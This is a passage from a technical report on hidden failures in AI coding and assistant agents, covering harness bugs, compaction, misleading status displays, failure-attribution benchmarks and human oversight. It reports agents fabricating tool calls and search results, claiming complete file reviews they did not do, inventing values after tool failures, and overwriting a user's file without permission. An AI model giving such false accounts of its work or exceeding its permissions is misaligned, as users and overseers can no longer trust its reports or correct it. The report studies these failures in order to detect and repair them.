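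### Claims of work that never happened

In Codex issue 6562, the agent described checks in a browser's developer tools, which it could not access. CrewAI issue 3154 shows in more detail how a harness can let such a claim through.

The CrewAI agent in that report follows a text template. The model names a tool under "Action" and writes the tool's input, such as search terms, under "Action Input". The harness should then run the tool and add its output under "Observation". This repeats until the model writes a "Final Answer". In *Agent does not actually invoke tools, only simulates tool usage*, redvelvets describes asking such an agent to research AI in healthcare with a web search tool. The model wrote the entire exchange itself, including three searches, a list of results for each and a final answer. The search tool never ran, and neither the logs nor the tracing software showed a call.

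*Fix Issue #3154* (qizwiz, 2025), a proposed repair, traces the problem to CrewAI's parser. When the parser found "Final Answer:", it ended the run without checking whether the same reply also requested a tool. The repair adds nine lines that raise an exception if a reply contains both. It replaced an earlier attempt of more than 500 lines that looked for file changes after a tool call. That attempt could not work because the harness never reached the code that runs tools.

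An automated code reviewer found a flaw in the new version too. In normal use, CrewAI calls the parser through a wrapper that catches every exception and returns the raw reply as a finished answer. The wrapper would catch the new error and accept the invented research as before. The tests passed only because they called the parser directly.

### Loss of completed work through compaction

In Codex issue 5957, the case from Chen and colleagues, compaction dropped the edits to a Java project from the agent's context. The agent then made a new plan, which was a reasonable response to a context that showed no completed work, rather than a fabrication.

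Compaction is common enough in long coding sessions for this to matter. In data from SyFI TraceLab at the University of Washington, 4.4% of 5,319 Claude sessions and 17.4% of 2,739 Codex sessions had at least one compaction. The affected Codex sessions averaged about four each. Most compactions happened while the agent was working through tool results, when a user is less likely to be watching than just after sending a message. The data don't show how often compaction led to lost work, and many compactions may do no harm.

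Users have described cases of harm from compaction. The forum post *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS* describes an agent that spent more than three hours announcing a plan, reading files, reaching compaction and starting again, without making the edits. Another post, *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, reports that after compaction the agent may remember its broad goal but forget which tests it has run and whether they passed.

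### How often agents claim success falsely

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured false claims on tasks where nothing was broken. Twelve models were given five jobs that required reading a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service and a review of mathematical proofs. The files fit within every model's context limit. Each model did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, which made 1,140 runs in total.

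The researchers checked the tool records to see which files the agent had opened. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. A separate model then compared the agent's report with this record. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and they counted how many each group of reports missed:

| Coverage and report | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
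|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In 80.4% of the runs that missed files, the agent misled the user by claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

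These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against that model.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also found false claims of success in simulated customer service. Agents made them in almost half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, for example by announcing a refund that was not in the database. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Independent checking may explain the difference, but telecom was the only set of tasks in the study that allowed it.

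### Does the fault lie with the model or the system?

Wu considers fabrication a fault of the system. On this view, the model wrote coherent text from its context in all four incidents, as it was trained to do, but the assistant had given it a polluted context. The weekly review only weakly supports this view, because a script produced the review after the model call had failed.

The way a tool fails can strongly affect whether a model answers honestly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call tools that never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rate of dishonest answers was zero when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% when it reported success and returned a redacted value. None of the nine agent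 frameworks they examined had a standard prompt that told the model what to do when a tool failed.

Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only the returned content. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result and in 16.0% after an explicit denial.

But the fabrication rate also depends on the model. Under the same faults, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, although they reached the correct answer about equally often. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised the average fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6%. Polluted context also cannot explain the false claims in the file reviews, where the tools worked and the agents could have read every file.

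Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. A grader that reads only the final report cannot tell finished work from a convincing false claim, and it may give a lower score when the agent admits a gap. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI has since trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

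Whether people blame the model or the harness affects who fixes a bug. Chen and colleagues studied 255 bugs, and in 168 of them users blamed the harness or proposed a change to it. Developers merged a harness fix for only one of the 20 bugs in which the model had invented a statement, and they explicitly attributed five of the 20 to the model. In Codex issue 10828, the agent promised to keep working and return with results, but its turn had already ended. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, and a developer replied that little could be done except through training. The request was reasonable because the harness can detect that a turn has ended, whatever the model has promised.

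The two causes can also be hard to separate. Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes an OpenAI insider who says the company trains Codex models together with their harness, including compaction. A model's behavior after compaction may therefore depend on both the summary and the training. Operators usually cannot retrain an agent's model, so they can repair only the harness and the context.

### Keeping errors and alerts out of the context

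In Wu's assistant, a scanner now checks whether scripts send diagnostics to standard error. Programs tag the alerts they issue, and a proxy removes the tagged alerts from the chat history before the model receives it. The assistant also labels each source with one of five credibility levels when it adds the source to a prompt.

The alert filter would have kept the conversation free of the alert that led to the invented remedy, and a label explaining the list of papers might have prevented the false release. Neither measure would stop a model from claiming browser checks it never ran, because misplaced text did not cause that claim.

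### Prompt rules

Nine of the assistant's jobs share a set of prompt rules with six levels of strictness. The rules range from a general ban on inventing facts to bans on exact phrases from past incidents. At the higher levels, the model must also label each claim that connects different subjects as either strong evidence or a weak association.

The targeted patterns included long causal chains and claims that one thing "therefore" had to follow from another. After Wu introduced the defenses, these patterns fell by 53–92% in one job. Tagged claims rose from none to about nine a day.

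False reports may not have fallen by the same amount, because a model can make an unsupported claim without using a targeted pattern, or label a false claim as strong evidence. The comparison also covers only one job, has no control group, and was made while the system's other defenses were changing. Wu treats prompt rules as the last layer of protection, after clean data channels and labels of origin.

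Sethi and colleagues tested a narrower rule under controlled conditions. The model had to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, and to choose `FAILED` whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. This reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a named way to report failure, reduced them only to 6.5%. A program can also read the status line and stop the job. However, every tool result in the test was unusable, so the experiment does not show how often the rule would make a model reject good data.

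Prompt rules are less useful when the data look normal. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value, which cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. The rule did not reduce fabrication when results were partial (38% before and 40% after), because the agents had not noticed that anything was missing. Even an explicit warning may not be enough. Dip and colleagues found that agents continued to report suspect counts after being warned.

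### Comparing claims with the tool-call record

A harness already records which tools ran and what they returned, so it can check some claims without asking the model. In Codex issue 6562, this check would have exposed the false account because the agent made no browser calls.

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that combines such checks with advice from a stronger model. Before the monitor accepts an answer, its code checks whether the main values appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. It helped less with partial results, where fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. The $32,000 revenue figure from the start of this report would pass these checks, because it is the correct sum of the rows the tool returned.

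Asking another model to read the record and judge the outcome works less well. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, five models tried to distinguish false successes from real ones in customer service. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the work was done.

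When each method could select 10% of the runs for human review, a simple classifier trained on word patterns found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's selections were false alarms, and it needed new examples for each domain, so it is better suited to choosing runs for review than to blocking answers automatically.

The user who wrote about GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark suggests addressing work lost in compaction with a short task ledger stored outside the conversation. The harness could fill in the changed files, commands and test results from its own tool-call record and return them to the model after each compaction. The agent would then not have to rely on a summary for a record of its earlier work.

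## How can the interface show a state the agent is not in?

Even when an agent's own report is accurate, the software that displays it can mislead. A status line or chat window is often a separate program that works out the agent's state from events, which are short messages such as "turn started" and "turn completed". OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, for example, streams these events so other companies can build their own interfaces to Codex.

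An interface that receives "turn started" may display "Working" until it receives "turn completed". If that last event gets lost, "Working" stays on the screen after the agent has stopped. Interface errors fall into four kinds:

| Kind | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| Stale status | A state that was true earlier, such as "Working" after the work has ended |
| Missing output | Nothing, although the agent produced something or tried to |
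| Altered output | Text that differs from what the agent produced |
| Detail hidden by design | A summary without the part the person needed |

### Stale status

In Codex issue 4337, which Chen and colleagues analyzed, the agent stayed in the "working" state after a command had timed out. Codex reads a command's output through pipes, which are channels between running programs (processes). The reader gets an end-of-file signal only when every process that can write to the pipe has closed it. The failure took five steps:

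1. The model asked for a shell command, and the harness started it.
2. The command started a child process, which inherited access to the same pipes.
3. The command ran past its time limit, so the harness's wrapper killed the main process but left the child running.
4. The harness waited for the end-of-file signal before moving on.
5. The child kept a pipe open, so the signal never came. The model never learned of the timeout and could not try another command.

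Electroid's steps to reproduce the hang amount to running `sleep 30 & exit 0`. This command starts a 30-second background process and exits immediately, but Codex waits for the background process. Electroid's proposed fix kills the whole process group instead of only the main process.

In five of the seven Codex hangs that Chen and colleagues collected, the model had taken a valid action that the harness could not finish or recover from.

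"Working" was partly true in issue 4337, because the harness was waiting. In other cases the work has finished and only the display is wrong. In *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, Cassio_Sasaya describes subagents (helpers that another agent starts) that the code editor Cursor still listed in its "Working" panel, although their transcripts recorded a successful end and no process was running. The stop buttons did nothing, and the entries remained after a full restart of the editor. A staff member replied that Cursor's developers had run into the same bug the week before.

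A second Cursor report, *With the latest release, every terminal task launched stays in running state*, describes a July 2026 version in which finished commands stayed marked as "Running" while their timers kept counting. A staff member asked whether the agent was blocked or only the indicator was wrong, and the user answered that the agent was working normally. The user needed to distinguish the two problems because only a blocked agent needs immediate help, but they look the same on the screen. The timer didn't help distinguish them, since an interface can run a timer or a spinner without receiving anything from the agent.

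A stale status can also mislead the agent. In *Antigravity doesn't detect when a command is done*, a report about Google's coding tool Antigravity, the log recorded that a command had failed with exit code 1. When the agent checked 19 seconds later, the status was still "RUNNING". Another report on the same product, *Bug*, describes finished commands that the tool listed as "running for 6+ hours". The agent would keep checking such a command for five to ten minutes or more, until the user canceled the wait and pasted in the output.

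Old events, like missing ones, can make the interface show the wrong state. When a user resumed an interrupted Codex session, the interface rebuilt the conversation by replaying its stored events. It treated an old "turn started" event as live and could get stuck on "Working" or "Reconnecting...". The fix, *Prevent replayed runtime events from forcing active status*, still uses old events to rebuild the transcript but no longer lets them set the current status.

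In Codex issue 10828, a stale message rather than a stale indicator showed the wrong state. The agent wrote "I'm continuing now", although its turn was over. A message without a tool call ends a Codex turn, according to Bolin. This message therefore probably stopped the work. The interface could have corrected the message by displaying "Turn ended" underneath.

### Missing output

In Gemini-CLI issue 7223, the harness dropped the user's prompt after the model returned an empty reply. This often happened after the agent had loaded a large set of files into its context. When its retries fail, Gemini-CLI now displays the error "The model failed to respond after multiple attempts", which at least lets the user know to ask again.

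Wu's assistant once went silent for 13 hours although every component worked as designed. After dealing with an alert, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The model treated the file as an ordinary scratch file, but the software running the agent reserved it for periodic check-ins. Whenever the file contained text, the software prompted the model to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. The gateway that sent messages to the owner removed the code word.

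From then on, the model answered every message from the owner with the code word, and the gateway removed the entire text of each reply. To the owner, this looked the same as a crash or a lost connection. Wu's proxy now intercepts any attempt by the model to write to the file and substitutes a harmless placeholder. The gateway could also have caught the problem by raising an alert whenever filtering emptied a reply to the owner.

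An interface can also fail to display output it has received. In *Regression after v26.227.1448 (747)*, yplakosh reports that the Codex desktop app stopped drawing progress while its window was in focus. The full result appeared all at once when the operation finished. Switching to another app and back updated the display before then.

Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists a similar loss in teams of agents. A member's final answer sometimes failed to reach the agent in charge, which received only a notice that the member was available. The same release fixed a bug that silently overwrote a session's transcript when the session moved to a folder that already had a transcript with the same identifier. Users could then no longer check the overwritten transcript for what the screen had left out.

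According to Anthropic (2026), when a tool server asked the user to fill in a form during a cloud session, Claude Code cancelled the request without showing it to the user. Claude Code has displayed the form since October 31, 2026.

### Altered output

The messaging app that Wu used folds any message longer than about 4,000 characters, a limit its documentation does not mention. The assistant's long messages therefore appeared folded on the owner's phone, although it had sent the full text, and no test on the development machine could reveal this. A warning is safer at the beginning of a long digest than at the end, where the app may fold it away.

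In another of Wu's jobs, the code read the model's answer in groups of three lines and identified each part by its line number. The model occasionally left out a line, which shifted every later part by one place. Users then received messages with a row of separator characters where the title should have been. That fault was visible, but a shift that put one item's description under another item's title might have looked normal. Wu now requires code to find each part by its label.

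Special characters can change text without leaving a trace on the screen. In Gemini-CLI issue 3037, the model wrote a commit message (the note that describes a change to a project) that contained backticks. The shell treats text between backticks as a command to run, so it dropped that text from the message. The project's history would then show a different message from the one the model wrote.

### Detail hidden by design

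An interface can also leave out detail deliberately. In early 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to display lines such as "Read 4 files" instead of the files' names. Boris Cherny, who works on the product, explained the change on Hacker News. He wrote that the first version could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, whereas newer models often ran for minutes, hours or days. The longer runs produced more output than many users wanted to see in a terminal. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month, and he said most users preferred it.

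Several users objected that the file names had helped them intervene early. One, a chief technology officer, explained that in a large code base, files containing the word "payment" may belong to unrelated parts of the business. He wanted to see which files the agent opened in the first three seconds so he could safely turn to other work. Another user asked what anyone could do with only the number of files.

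Cherny replied that "verbose mode" now displayed the file names but not the rest of its former output, and he agreed that Anthropic probably should have renamed it. He also wrote that slow terminals made it hard to display many messages at once. Other users rejected this reason and blamed how Claude Code draws its screen.

The thread doesn't show how many users lost something they needed, because people who dislike a change are more likely to comment on it. Cherny gave no figures for the preference he reported. Most users may prefer a shorter display, while a minority relied on the file names to catch mistakes. A collapsed line could serve both groups better if it still displayed anything unusual, for example "Read 4 files, 1 not found".

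Some users also wanted the model's reasoning back after Claude Code hid it by default. One had often seen the model write that it needed to look at several things and then not do so, and had interrupted it at those points. Turning the reasoning back on restores only part of it. patrick (2026), in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, looked for the reasoning in the session logs on his own computer and found an encrypted signature with no readable text. The reasoning on the screen was a summary, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the full text is available only to customers with a special agreement.

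The post shows that a user cannot check the summaries against the original, so they are weak evidence of why an agent did something. It does not show that the summaries are inaccurate. The user can still record the agent's inputs, outputs and actions.

Hidden detail is riskier when a person has to approve an action. Claude Code lists actions that its safety checks recently blocked, and the user can approve them from that list. Since October 30, 2026, it has not let the user approve an action there if they can't read all of it, even if only because the terminal window is too short.

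### Commands and outcomes

Operators faced a similar display problem during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. But the light depended on the electrical signal to the valve, so it showed only that the control system had commanded the valve to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before anyone shut a backup valve, and part of the reactor core melted.

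Agent software often has the same flaw. In Wu's assistant, one script restarted the gateway and reported success without checking that the gateway was healthy. Another displayed a green check mark after the operating system had rejected a new job schedule. Both messages meant only that the script had issued a command, but the person reading them assumed that the command had worked.

The remedy is to display a measurement of the result. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen that lists many Claude Code sessions. The shape of each session's icon shows whether its process is alive. The text beside the icon comes from the session's own output or a small model's summary, so it could repeat an agent's false claim. If the session has opened a pull request, the row shows the request's number in a color that depends on automatic checks and human review. Anthropic tells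 users to rely on this number for the result of such tasks.

A yellow status can mean that the checks are running, that a reviewer has not answered or that the checks have failed. A person who sees yellow in the morning has to open the request to learn whether to wait or act.

### The age of a status

A status is more useful when the interface also shows the time of the latest evidence for it. In Anthropic's list, the age beside a working session is the time since it started, so "2h" could describe an agent that produced output five seconds ago or one that stopped responding an hour ago. A separate panel does show how long a session has been waiting for the user.

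Cassio_Sasaya suggests that Cursor compare its "Working" entries with the transcripts and the running processes, and apply a time limit to tasks that produce no output. A long test or download may be silent for many minutes while working properly, so passing the limit doesn't prove that a task has failed. The interface can replace "Working" with "No update for 20 minutes", which is true whether or not the task is still working.

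### "Nothing happened" and "unknown"

A blank space in the interface can mean that nothing happened or that the interface has no information. Wu found the same ambiguity in diagnostic tools that returned empty results when the operating system blocked them from reading certain files. The assistant originally recorded these results as normal, but now labels them as denied.

Anthropic has made similar changes to Claude Code. When a user returns to a session, it now displays "Catching up…" until its messages are up to date. In Claude Code's automatic mode, software checks each action before it runs. The main screen used to display nothing when this check gave no answer about a subagent's action. Since November 3, 2026, it has displayed a notice.

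The same approach would have helped in most of the incidents above:

| What the interface can establish | Misleading display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| The command timed out, but a child process is still running | "Working" | "Command timed out; a background process is still running" |
| The turn ended after the model promised more work | "I'm continuing now" | The same message, followed by "Turn ended; nothing is running" |
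| No event has arrived for 20 minutes | "Working" | "No update for 20 minutes; state unknown" |
| The gateway removed the whole reply | Nothing | "The assistant replied, but a filter removed the text" |
| A search ran and found no files | Nothing | "No files found" |
| The system blocked the search | Nothing | "Could not search: permission denied" |
| A restart command has gone out | "Restarted" | "Restart requested; waiting for a health check" |

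## Why is the cause so hard to find afterwards?

Someone who notices a failure still has to find its cause before they can repair it. Agent systems make this difficult in four ways. The symptom may appear many steps after the fault, and nobody can repeat the run exactly. The system may not have recorded the decisive evidence, and the fault may lie in the interaction between components that each work correctly on their own.

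### Late symptoms

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16, when comparing the rankings, another agent left out the film in tenth place and included the one just below it. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. To find the mistake, a person has to trace the count back to the comparison and then check the comparison against the retrieved table. Here the mistake came only three steps before the answer, but a long run can have hundreds of steps.

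In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how a fault's position in a run affects diagnosis. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems. In Magentic-One, where one agent directs several specialists, automated diagnosis found 52% of the faults in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. The researchers suggest that a bad early plan may have no visible effect until later work fails. Position made little difference in the other two systems.

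### Runs that nobody can repeat exactly

A programmer often finds a bug by running the program again with the same input. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that this only works if the program behaves the same way each time, and an agent can respond differently to identical inputs. The bugs that Chen and colleagues collected from four agent projects could also depend on the length of the context, the state of the user's files and the model version. To reproduce the Codex case in which compaction dropped the edits to a Java project, a developer would need a similarly long session and a summary with the same omission. A rerun could also repeat irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a payment.

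Chen and colleagues recommend saving the model's reply and testing the harness with it instead of a live model call. Developers can then check whether a changed harness handles the reply properly, without waiting for the model to repeat the mistake. The test does not show how often the model makes the mistake.

### Missing evidence

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested how much a diagnosis depends on what the trace contains. Its synthetic workflows had to update a particular record, such as a support ticket. In the faulty runs, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record. Some steps later, another component looked up the reference, and the workflow successfully updated that record. A final check then found the mismatch. Five models had to decide whether each run had failed and which step had introduced the fault.

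With the full trace, the models identified the correct step in 33.8% to 97.2% of the faulty runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 shared the highest score. The researchers then cut each trace down to general fields that fit OpenTelemetry's conventions. The models still detected almost every failure, but none found the faulty step more than 0.5% of the time. About 99% of their answers named the incorrect update, which was the symptom, instead of the earlier choice of reference that caused it.

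Removing only the content of that choice from the full trace reduced the score to zero for all five models. Zhu and Pu selected the OpenTelemetry fields conservatively, so other OpenTelemetry traces may be more informative. Still, the result shows that a trace can be good enough to raise an alarm but almost useless for finding the cause.

### The 60-day backup failure

Wu traces the personal assistant's longest silent failures to what he calls seams, the places where components meet. The tests covered individual components well, but only the combinations that somebody had thought to test.

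In the longest case, the assistant's backups to an external disk failed for 60 days with the error EPERM, which means "operation not permitted". The code doesn't identify the rule that forbids the operation. Over several weeks, Wu investigated and rejected six explanations:

| Hypothesis | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Filesystem format | The disk's format did not suit the backup |
| Ownership | The files belonged to a different user account |
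| Access-control lists | An additional permission rule blocked the backup |
| Contention | A background program was using the disk |
| Snapshot locks | A saved snapshot of the disk kept part of it locked |
| Disconnection | The disk was losing its physical connection |

The answer came from the audit log of macOS, the computer's operating system. macOS restricts access to some locations, and by default it does not grant full disk access to processes started by cron, the job scheduler. The scheduler, the disk and the access restrictions all worked as designed, but together they prevented the backup.

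The same restriction had blocked the diagnostic tools, and the assistant recorded their empty results as normal. These tools included commands that list open files, access rules and snapshots, which were directly relevant to three of the six hypotheses. An empty list of open files would normally suggest that no other program was using the disk, but here it could also mean that macOS had blocked access to the list. The three hypotheses were wrong, but the empty results were not valid evidence against them.

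In outline, a check can discard or keep such a refusal like this:

```bash
open_files=$(lsof /Volumes/Backup 2>/dev/null)   # discards any error
open_files=$(lsof /Volumes/Backup 2>errors.txt)  # keeps any error in a file
```

With the second version, whoever diagnoses the failure can check `errors.txt` before treating an empty list as normal. Wu's tools now keep error output separate this way.

Wu credits the eventual diagnosis to taking a new kind of measurement each time a hypothesis was rejected, instead of making a speculative change to the code. Speculative changes are tempting because they may fix something real. Wu mentions an ownership repair that corrected a real fault but had no effect on the EPERM error it was meant to fix. He also warns that an AI collaborator can match symptoms to plausible fixes very quickly. In another incident, five fixes in a row failed to solve a problem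 that required copying a single file.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the causes of an incident into three layers. The trigger is the event that starts it, the amplifier is a design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing or understanding it. The backup failure can be divided like this:

| Layer | In the backup failure | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
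| Trigger | macOS refused the backup access to the disk | Grant the permission |
| Amplifier | The backup and the tools for investigating it were subject to the same restriction | Run the diagnostic tools with separate permissions |
| Concealer | The diagnosis recorded blocked tools' empty output as normal | Record "access denied" as a separate result |

Wu's general examples include an EPERM error as a trigger and a blocked diagnostic tool as a concealer. He does not name an amplifier for this incident, so the middle row is an inference.

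The division helps in choosing repairs. Wu argues that possible triggers are unlimited, whereas the amplifiers and concealers are part of the system and its owner can remove them. Every recurrence in his records followed a repair that fixed only the trigger. He calls such repairs cosmetic, which is too strong for this case because the backup could not work without the permission. But granting the permission would not have helped with the next blocked tool, while recording refusals properly would have.

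### The dispute over who should repair a bug

When a fault arises between the model and the harness, people may disagree about which one to change. Chen and colleagues compared the positions of users and developers on the 255 bugs in their study. They inferred users' positions from proposed code changes and complaints, and counted a merged code change as a decision by developers to repair the harness.

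| Repair target | Users | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, alone or with the model | 168 | 62 |
| Model | 7 | 39 |
| No clear target | 80 | 116 |
| No response | – | 38 |

Direct contradictions were uncommon. A user asked for a change to the harness and a developer attributed the problem to the model in only 19 cases. More often, developers asked for more information or closed a proposed change without saying where the fix belonged. Users wrote a code change for 114 of the bugs, and developers merged one for 43 of them.

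In Codex issue 5807, one of the direct contradictions, the agent overwrote a user's changes to a file without permission. The user suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying the model's edits. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

When an agent overwrites a user's changes, the resulting file alone doesn't show whether the harness or the model was at fault. The harness may have given the model an old copy of the file, or the model may have had the user's changes in its context and ignored them. Developers can only tell which happened from a record of the exact context and the model's reply. Many reports lack this evidence, and because the bug may not recur, developers often cannot collect it later. Even with a complete record, they may not know whether to change the model or the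 harness, since the harness can sometimes block a mistake that began in the model.

*CARE* (2026), which presents a method for improving customer-service agents, describes a more systematic way to find the cause of a failure. The method first collects the full run, the tool results, and the instructions and tool definitions the model received, along with any recent changes to them. Where possible, it then replays the case while varying the model, the instructions and the harness separately. If the failure disappears only when the harness changes, for example, the harness is the likely cause. If the test can't isolate a cause, the method keeps the label "unknown". Identifying the cause correctly matters because training a model on a wrongly assigned failure could teach it to work around a broken tool.

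### How well can software find the faulty step?

Automated failure attribution is the task of reading the record of a failed run and identifying the agent and step responsible. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, but they define it differently. Deng and colleagues choose the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, while Chen, Wang and colleagues choose the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, the decisive error is the invention under the first definition and the missed check under the second. Human experts also disagreed about the responsible step when they first labeled TraceElephant independently. Their agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

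The best-known early benchmarks, Who&When and TRAIL, date from 2025. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. A model given the whole record of a run at once found the right step about 13% of the time. TRAIL contains 148 runs in which people marked 841 errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a 2026 audit of 143 of the TRAIL runs, found that GPT-4o never named the exact step. Always guessing the middle step would have been correct in 10% of the research runs and 3% of the programming runs.

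Newer methods do better on Who&When. The DeFA method from Deng and colleagues maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then follows suspected mistakes through that map. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, work backward from the final answer through the handoffs between agents. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, train a small classifier to recognize faulty steps from patterns of words and characters. The leading 2026 results include:

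| Benchmark | Failed runs | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | An agent that can rerun parts of the system | 33.3% |
| LongRCA | 1,140, averaging 156 steps | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 text runs with deliberately inserted errors | RecordRoute | 90.9% |

The last result doesn't reliably predict performance on ordinary failures. RecordRoute found only 27.1% of the faulty steps in TraceElephant, where the errors arose naturally. On Who&When Pro, where the errors were inserted, it still scored 86.8% after the researchers hid the content words and the task, which suggests inserted errors leave recognizable patterns in the text. When they tested it on agent frameworks absent from its training data, it found 49.0% of the faults, about the same as always choosing the last step.

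Errors in long runs remain hard to locate. On LongRCA, CoLFA scored only 36.2% even when answers up to five steps off in either direction counted as correct. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports similarly low scores on programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, located between 13% and 23% of the critical errors, even though answers up to three steps too early also counted.

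A stronger model does not necessarily help much. CoLFA found 46.2% of the faulty steps in Who&When with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 46.7% with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. A model can also find relevant evidence without identifying the cause. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), a test with agents that handle both images and text, the best system scored 75.7 out of 100 for citing evidence but 39.3 for locating the original error.

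These tools may still save time by narrowing the search. On 126 natural failures, RecordRoute's first choice was correct 37.5% of the time, but its top three included the faulty step 77.8% of the time. A person could inspect those three steps first and return to the full record if none explained the failure.

### What the benchmarks assume about the trace

Most of these benchmarks assume that the record contains enough evidence to identify the fault. *CodeTracer* (2026), for example, selected runs with "sufficient in-trace evidence". This makes sense for comparing methods, but it excludes many of the cases in which the error was never recorded.

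Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of its cases. On their own benchmark, adding the inputs and the system's configuration raised the share of correctly identified steps from 17% to 30%. Letting the diagnostic agent rerun parts of the system raised it to 33%.

The benchmarks also start with a run known to have failed, and some provide the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the best average on TraceElephant falls from 33.3% to 27.6%. An operator who suspects a silent failure often has no correct answer to compare with.

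Most of the tests also require the method to choose one of the recorded steps, even though the evidence may not support a choice. Zhu and Pu created such cases by removing details until two runs with different faults had identical traces, so the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When the remaining trace was fairly detailed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a single cause every time, while GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out alternative causes first reduced the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 5, but did not change it for the other two.

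A confident answer of this kind would not have helped much in the backup investigation. The backup's EPERM error was visible, but the explanation was in the macOS audit log, which Wu had not been examining.

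## What do hidden failures do to human supervision and intervention?

A person can stop an agent before anyone knows the cause of a failure, and often should. But five things have to happen before the stop takes effect, and a hidden failure can prevent any of them:

| Link | What has to happen | How a hidden failure breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A person or program notices the failure | The faulty tool returns HTTP 200, so no check fails |
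| Notification | Someone who can act receives an alert | The error goes to a log that nobody reads |
| Understanding | That person learns what is wrong | The alert contains only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Decision | The person chooses to wait, correct or stop | The screen still shows "Working", so waiting seems reasonable |
| Effect | The stop or correction works | The stop button does nothing |

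The delays at each link add up. If an agent takes one action every *s* seconds, the number of actions it takes before it stops is:

actions = (*t*(detect) + *t*(notify) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop)) / *s*

Wu's assistant once went silent for 13 hours. An agent that acted every 30 seconds would take 1,560 actions in that time. If those actions were file reads, the only harm might be the money spent, but if they were bookings, they could take weeks to undo.

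### Detection and ownership

Many organizations that use agents have no reliable way to notice bad output. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Splunk, which sells observability software, sponsored the survey. Sixty-two percent of respondents frequently rely on agents to find out why their systems broke, but 56% cannot measure the quality of the agents' output.

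In Splunk's survey, 85% of respondents consider it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% say they can reliably catch this. The second figure may be too high, because a team that misses an invented answer usually doesn't know it. The survey also measures opinions rather than tested ability, and Splunk benefits if companies think they need better monitoring.

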